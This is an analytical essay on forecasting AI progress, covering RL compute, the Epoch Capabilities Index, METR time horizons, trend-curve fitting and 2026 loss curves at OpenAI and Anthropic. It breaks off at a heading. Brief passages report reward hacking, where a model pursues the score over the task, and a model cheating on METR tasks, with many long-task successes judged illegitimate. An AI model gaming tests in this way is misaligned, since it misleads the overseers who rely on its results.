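RL compute started small, so for a while developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But once RL takes about as much compute as pretraining, further increases have to come mostly from growth in total compute, which has been about fivefold a year for the largest runs. The acceleration of 2024 might therefore have been a one-time gain from RL compute catching up with pretraining.

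A rough calculation shows how much catching up could be worth. Moving from R1-Zero's 3.75% to equality with pretraining means a 27-fold increase in RL compute. If each tenfold increase adds 6.5 points, as it did between o1 and o3, the total is about 9 points, or eight months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. After that, RL compute growing fivefold a year would add about 4.5 points annually. Together with the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models were gaining, progress would slow to 10 or 11 points a year. (The estimate is probably generous to RL, because o3 also reasoned for longer than o1. It also treats Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's as having the same scale, which is only roughly true.)

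xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025 as having used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the other leading developers were at a similar stage, progress should have slowed soon afterwards. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the ECI rose by 12.5 points in ten months, which is about 15 a year. A return to the old rate would have given 5 points, so the strongest version of the argument looks wrong. The milder slowdown in the calculation would have given about 9. The difference from 12.5 is smaller than the error in comparing two models, so the data can't rule it out.

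Better pretraining may also have hidden a decline in RL's contribution, if the ECI kept rising at its old pace in 2026 while the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster. METR's hypothesis about extra reasoning tokens is an alternative explanation.

nostalgebraist proposes a different version, in which each company's rate of progress roughly doubles once, when it scales up RL for reasoning. In this version the higher rate continues afterwards. Catching up on compute wouldn't cause that by itself, so better RL methods or a growing supply of training tasks would have to sustain it.

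A developer could also give RL several times more compute than pretraining, and the totals Anthropic disclosed suggest that Anthropic could do so. The obstacle may be time, because Epoch AI pointed out that RL is more serial than pretraining, so adding chips speeds it up less. The model has to write a solution one token at a time before it can be graded, and it needs those grades before it can produce much better solutions.

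### The cost of longer answers

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes some observers' suspicion that recent progress came from increasingly expensive answers and will slow when customers stop paying for them. Its argument covers the tasks that METR uses to measure time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. A commenter on the post proposes checking whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon.

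Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon doubles every four months and the cost of completing a task of that length doubles every three. After a year, the model can do tasks eight times as long at 16 times the cost. Each hour of human work it replaces costs twice as much, and within a few years the model could become more expensive than the person. If both double every four months, the cost per task still rises eightfold in a year, but the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. A rising cost per task is therefore weak evidence that progress is unsustainable, because the tasks are getting longer too.

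The history of ARC-AGI also counts against the suspicion. o3's 2024 score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, but within a year the same level of performance had become cheap enough that price was no longer a reason to dismiss it. Each new record may still depend on heavy spending when it first appears. It therefore helps forecasters to treat the first expensive demonstration of an ability as an early sign of what ordinary models will soon do cheaply.

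### Tasks that a program can mark

RL needs a huge number of marked attempts. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which was small by commercial standards, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems at every step, or about 1.6 million solutions over 200 steps. A program can mark that many mathematics answers cheaply, but no company could get experts to mark 1.6 million business plans, and a task that requires a week in a laboratory would take far too long to repeat on that scale. Developers can train a second model to imitate human markers, but RL then also rewards bad answers that the second model marks as good.

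Even automatic scoring can go wrong. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify an oversight in one of them. The model may learn to pursue the score instead of doing the task properly.

Gains on checkable tasks don't reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues gave a Gemma model and the Qwen model the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's coding but didn't help on every other task. Frontier developers train much larger models on a much wider mixture of tasks, so their gains may transfer better, but these results give no basis for assuming that they do.

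Because capability indices rely heavily on checkable tasks, GPT-4o and o3 probably differ less than their 22-point gap suggests on work such as writing a persuasive essay or judging a legal strategy. That would fit the small gains from post-training that Zhang and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than competition mathematics does.

To forecast a particular ability, forecasters can therefore ask whether a program could mark the work, how often the base model already succeeds, and how long one attempt takes. The answers can change, sometimes quickly. In early 2025, Epoch AI expected that AI agents would still be unable to do certain tasks that year, including repairing a computer's broken internet connection. It expected agents to lag in general because models had improved little at staying coherent over long tasks. But a developer can build thousands of simulated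 computers with broken connections and check automatically whether each one gets back online. The ability can then improve rapidly while outsiders watching training compute see nothing unusual.

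## Extending capability trends through calendar time

Forecasters can ignore inputs such as compute and extend a line through past scores. Such a line already includes the effects of RL and longer answers, which forecasts based on training compute missed. The method assumes that whatever raised the scores in the past will keep raising them at the same rate. Most of these forecasts use either the ECI or METR's time horizon. Both are statistical estimates, so a forecast depends on the estimation method as well as the models' capabilities.

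### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI used the same kind of formula for a separate index of mathematical ability. The expected score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 on the ECI scale and a discrimination of 0.2. Models at 130, 140 and 150 would then score 12%, 50% and 88%. With a discrimination of 0.4, they would score 2%, 50% and 98%.

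A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models don't need scores on the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

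The index is sensitive to small score changes on benchmarks near their ceiling. With a discrimination of 0.2, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5 points, or three months of progress at the recent rate. A few faulty questions could produce a difference of that size. The scores of older models are also less certain than those of recent ones. A table from Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 an interval of 18 points, from 114.6 to 132.7, which is three years of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. The interval for GPT-5.1 is only 3 points.

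### Estimating a time horizon

METR expresses ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than an index. Its suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the longest of which takes a person about 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

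METR (2026) models the chance that a model completes a task of human length $t$ as

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

The 50% time horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On that curve, Opus 4.6 would complete about 30% of 48-hour tasks.

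A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares them with the times of a new hire or a freelancer.

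METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential growth of horizons with release date is a finding about the models rather than a result of the formula.

### Eight curves tested on later data

A forecaster must also choose a shape for the trend. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from the WeirdML tasks. In the formulas below, $y$ is the measure and $t$ is time in years.

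| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A step and a new slope |
| Bent line | One line, or two with a breakpoint between them | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises |
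| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the scores available up to some date, predicted the scores that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fits used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error for the next observation and for all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had already chosen the six-month error as the main test.

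The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also held when Epoch AI filled in daily values to keep periods with many releases from counting for more.

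Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so the test doesn't settle how fast future progress will be. Suppose a time horizon doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the horizon has grown about 10-fold, compared with 8-fold under a constant four-month doubling time. This difference is smaller than METR's error on a single model. After two years the growth is about 415-fold instead of 64-fold, and after 40 months the faster curve reaches infinity. A forecaster with one year of data couldn't rule out the faster curve, even though nobody can take its prediction of an infinite horizon literally.

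The success of the reasoning split is also less useful to forecasters than it looks. Nobody can fit a line to reasoning models before some exist, so this curve could not have predicted the 2024 break. Epoch AI repeated the test many times, but all the repeats on a given measure covered the same period, which contained only one large change. They are strong evidence that progress sped up, but little evidence about which kind of curve will predict the next change.

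WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Developers haven't focused RL training on that setting, which could explain the difference. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of slope.

Estimates of how much progress sped up in 2024 range from 40% to about threefold. The Epoch AI analysis that found a 90% speedup in the ECI found only a 40% speedup in METR's horizon, starting in October 2024. A 40% speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The fitting method probably explains some of the disagreement. If the two trend lines must meet at the breakpoint, the fit can't include a sudden step, so it tends to bend upward before the step happens. That may be why the ECI estimate put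 the change five months before o1-mini came out.

### From seven months per doubling to under four

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The table shows the doubling times from both versions and what each implies for a model that starts with a five-hour horizon.

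| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old and new combined | 196 days | 3.6× | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6× | 23 hours |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9× | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10× | 51 hours |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17× | 86 hours |

Much of the range comes from the choice of starting year, but the choice of tasks matters too. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, and that its mix of task difficulties is probably slightly different.

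According to Metavert, METR's data as of October 2026 showed time horizons doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. METR updated its chart again in November, with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

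The choice of doubling time soon dominates a forecast. From five hours, a year of progress leads to

$$5 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 16 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 5 \times 2^{12/3.5} \approx 54 \text{ hours}$$

depending on whether the horizon doubles every 7 months or every 3.5. After two years the forecasts are 54 and 580 hours. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is three years away at the slower rate and a year and a half away at the faster one.

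Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes choosing between the long-run and recent rates in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent rate might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

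Some forecasters expected the faster rate to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling every 3.5 months from 2024 on, but also sketched a return to seven months by the end of 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of that slowdown, although an average over several years would be slow to reflect it.

### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen if developers could no longer expand their compute so quickly, which a trend line cannot show. In its model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Algorithmic efficiency improves as developers use more compute $E$ for experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find.

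If $g$ stands for a growth rate, the first part gives

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute. In the long run, the second part makes algorithmic efficiency grow in proportion to experimental compute, so $g_A = r\,g_E$. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, both grow at the same rate $g$, and

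$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g$$

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $r$. With these values, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold if methods don't change. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments eventually lengthens it about 7.7-fold, because the experiments lead to better methods.

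OpenAI's own spending projection has compute growing at about the past rate until around 2028 and then slowing. Applying this method to that projection moves the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, the date implied by the simple trend, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the forecast is seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delays are longer for harder milestones because they are further away when the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given date, so it has further to go to reach the same task length.

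Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a method. In both families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope. That supports a constant $\varepsilon$, but they had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

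The most contestable assumption is that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its past rate, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would matter more, because developers could add them much faster than they can hire people.

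The model also starts from a constant seven-month doubling time, which later data contradict. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months from five hours in late 2025, they would reach a month around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The acceleration is also hard to explain with the model, in which horizons can grow faster only if total research compute does or if compute has started to yield more capability than before. The direction of the forecast still seems right, since a compute slowdown would remove one of the main causes of the trend, but the dates now look too late.

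### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's chart gives the same vertical distance to every tenfold increase in task length. Using METR's data on 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each of these increases also adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

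An ordinary improvement looks like a capability jump if it happens across a range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises. Nobody knows whether there is another such range above 30 hours, where METR's older suite had no tasks. If 160-hour tasks were barely harder than 40-hour ones, a slightly better model could have four times the measured horizon of its predecessor.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their statistical model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, those estimates nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good index of ability on software tasks, more like the ECI than it appears, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

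METR's choice of curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. In a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had originally failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve can account for such failures only by becoming shallower overall, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

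The human times add more uncertainty, since METR found that an expert's estimate of a task's length can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four. Some of the tasks with the longest estimates probably have them only because someone overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Errors like these mostly affect the level of the trend line, not its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than the date on which models reach a given horizon. At 129 days per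 doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easier ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when a model fails a good number of tasks, but the best models now fail very few in METR's older suite. Useful tasks were already scarce in 2025, when frontier models advanced through the range of one to four hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The 2026 suite doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but only five of those took 16 hours or longer, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31.

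The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range that would take 15 months to cover at the recent rate of growth. METR estimated 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

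The intervals are too wide for the chart to show whether a single release was a jump. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. A 129-day doubling time predicts a gain of only 43% over the 67 days that OpenAI recently took to replace its leading model.

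Cheating adds a different kind of error to time-horizon estimates. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's estimated horizon was about 11 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, so cheating inflates longer horizon estimates for other models too.

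Short release cycles make gaps in the data more likely. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it has published no time horizon for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A trend line fitted to the models it has measured depends partly on which ones it had time to test.

METR has responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to test on people because each attempt at a month-long task takes a month of a skilled person's time, and the person may fail.

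### Beyond coding and mathematics

The measures that accelerated focus heavily on coding and mathematics, so they may not represent other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The time-horizon measure does not suit some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a person needed did not reliably predict whether an AI would succeed.

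Within software, too, ordinary work differs from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. Extrapolating from ECI scores, he puts the frontier's 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

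Part of this gap comes from converting ECI scores to hours, since the longest 80% horizon in METR's own data in October was 3.1 hours. But that is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Another possible cause, raised by Naam's critics, is that some of the work staff give to AI is impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the requests, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible requests could therefore make a real-world horizon very short, but if their share stays the same, they don't so easily explain why the horizon grew slowly.

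In November METR also tested work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trend extrapolation can't yet predict when models will be able to design a useful evaluation.

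## The trend breaks at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rival explanations

Two reports from November 2026 suggest that AI progress sped up again after the 2024 trend break. The loss of OpenAI's base models began falling much faster in early 2026, and Anthropic's models have gained capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Researchers disagree about the cause of the new pace, and whether it will last depends on that cause.

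### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, measured on the same small set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the loss hardly changed for most of the next three years. Mowshowitz sees the improvement resume with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 only returned to roughly the level of GPT-4.5, the large model from early 2025 with a loss of 0.876. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

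Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, a ratio of about seven. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll. The break is clear in all of them, but the new slope is based on only about nine months of models.

### Anthropic's loss since Claude 1

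Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. The table gives the losses and dates reported by 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI where the article includes them. Anthropic in fact released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and announced Fable 5.2 in November.

| Model | Date | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
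| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
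| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from the internal models. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, which is about twice as fast. But internal models appear on the curve before customers can use them, so adding them at the end makes the line steeper. Among released models, the loss fell by only 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, about half as much. (Starting the fast period before Mythos Preview would make the acceleration look larger, because that model's own improvement would count towards it.)

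Anthropic's loss of 0.225 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732, because the companies measured loss on different text and may use different tokenizers. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that vocabulary size alone can produce different figures for two equally capable models. For the same reasons, the slopes of 0.04 a year at one company and 0.156 at the other can't be compared. The dates and rough shapes of the two curves can be, and so can base models from the same company.

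Even within one company, models with lower loss aren't always more capable. Anthropic's internal August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. It also scored below Opus 5.5, which had a higher loss.

### Loss levels and abilities

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should be expected at 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in just over six months at the new rate. At the old rate, it would take almost three and almost four years, respectively.

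Forecasting the date is easier than forecasting what the models will be able to do. Yudkowsky objected that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His objection also applies to the next range, for which Pachocki gives a loss but doesn't name an ability. Du and colleagues found some evidence for loss thresholds, since on some tasks models do no better than chance until their loss is low enough. But they could locate those thresholds only by using models that had already passed them.

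OpenAI has also made large gains in ability with no change in loss, such as from GPT-4o to o1. A loss of 0.76 may have been necessary for the mathematical results of 2026, but a base model with that loss and the post-training of 2023 would probably not have produced them.

OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to 机器之心. This link is narrower but seems more useful. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do immediately than to what it can do with time to think.

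### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from finished models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

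METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

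METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI's contribution it would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true ratio is 1.4, AI adds only 0.32. The uncertainty about the size of the acceleration therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share.

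Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured a different explanation, which appears in the public version only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

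Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

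### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027.

| Explanation | Pretraining loss | Capability indices | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Falls faster at companies with strong AI agents, after a delay | Rise faster at the same companies | Progress stays fast or accelerates until something else limits it |
| OpenAI catches up after a lull | Falls fast at OpenAI | No prediction for Anthropic | OpenAI returns to its long-run average |
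| RL reaches companies at different dates | Hardly changes | Rise about twice as fast after one break per company | No second acceleration, and perhaps a slowdown |
| Larger models | Drops when a larger model appears | Jump once | The old rate resumes from a higher level |
| Measurement artefacts | Appears to break | Needn't change | The break disappears on other text |

These explanations can be combined, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have sped up for different reasons.

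### The end of OpenAI's pretraining lull

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw connects this with OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining in the previous two years. On gw's reading of the dates, OpenAI had five or six months between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. That would be enough time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

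OpenAI's losses had a long flat stretch, and GPT-5.5 only returned to the level of GPT-4.5. Both facts support this explanation. If OpenAI has been catching up, the best guide to its future rate is its average rate over the flat stretch and the recovery. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in 44 months, or 0.041 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around May 2028, compared with April 2027 at the new rate.

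The unreleased model is some evidence against an early return to that average. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, equal to almost nine months of progress at the average rate but only about two at the new one. If OpenAI releases it in early 2027, the fast rate will have lasted about a year. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could conceivably see another "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If advances come in bursts, a forecast based on any constant slope will often be badly wrong.

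A two-year lull can't explain Anthropic's acceleration, because Anthropic had no such lull.

### Reinforcement learning at different dates

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break is the 2024 break arriving late. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had one acceleration, and Anthropic's higher starting rate then let it catch up with OpenAI. Many people now credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody did so for OpenAI's, because agents were then too weak. The same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, could explain both.

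If AI agents were the main cause, OpenAI should have accelerated again in 2026, since it has strong agents too. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27 points in nineteen months, or 17 a year. These rates are rough, because the earlier period includes the gain from the first reasoning models and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations, but they show no sign of a second acceleration.

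METR's lower estimate for all developers together also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, because companies that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller speedup after October 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

The main difficulty with the RL explanation is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a reasoning mode and scored well above its predecessor in February 2025, eight months before the break in METR's analysis. For RL to explain that break, Anthropic would have to have started small and expanded its RL much later. This is possible, but outsiders have no figures for Anthropic's RL compute over that period. RL also leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged, so it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss.

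If RL is the cause, the higher rate may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes RL's rapid growth to the scale of pretraining as a one-time effect that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Anthropic's break is now more than a year old, and its internal models gained another 10.5 points between August and November 2026, so no slowdown is visible yet.

### Larger models

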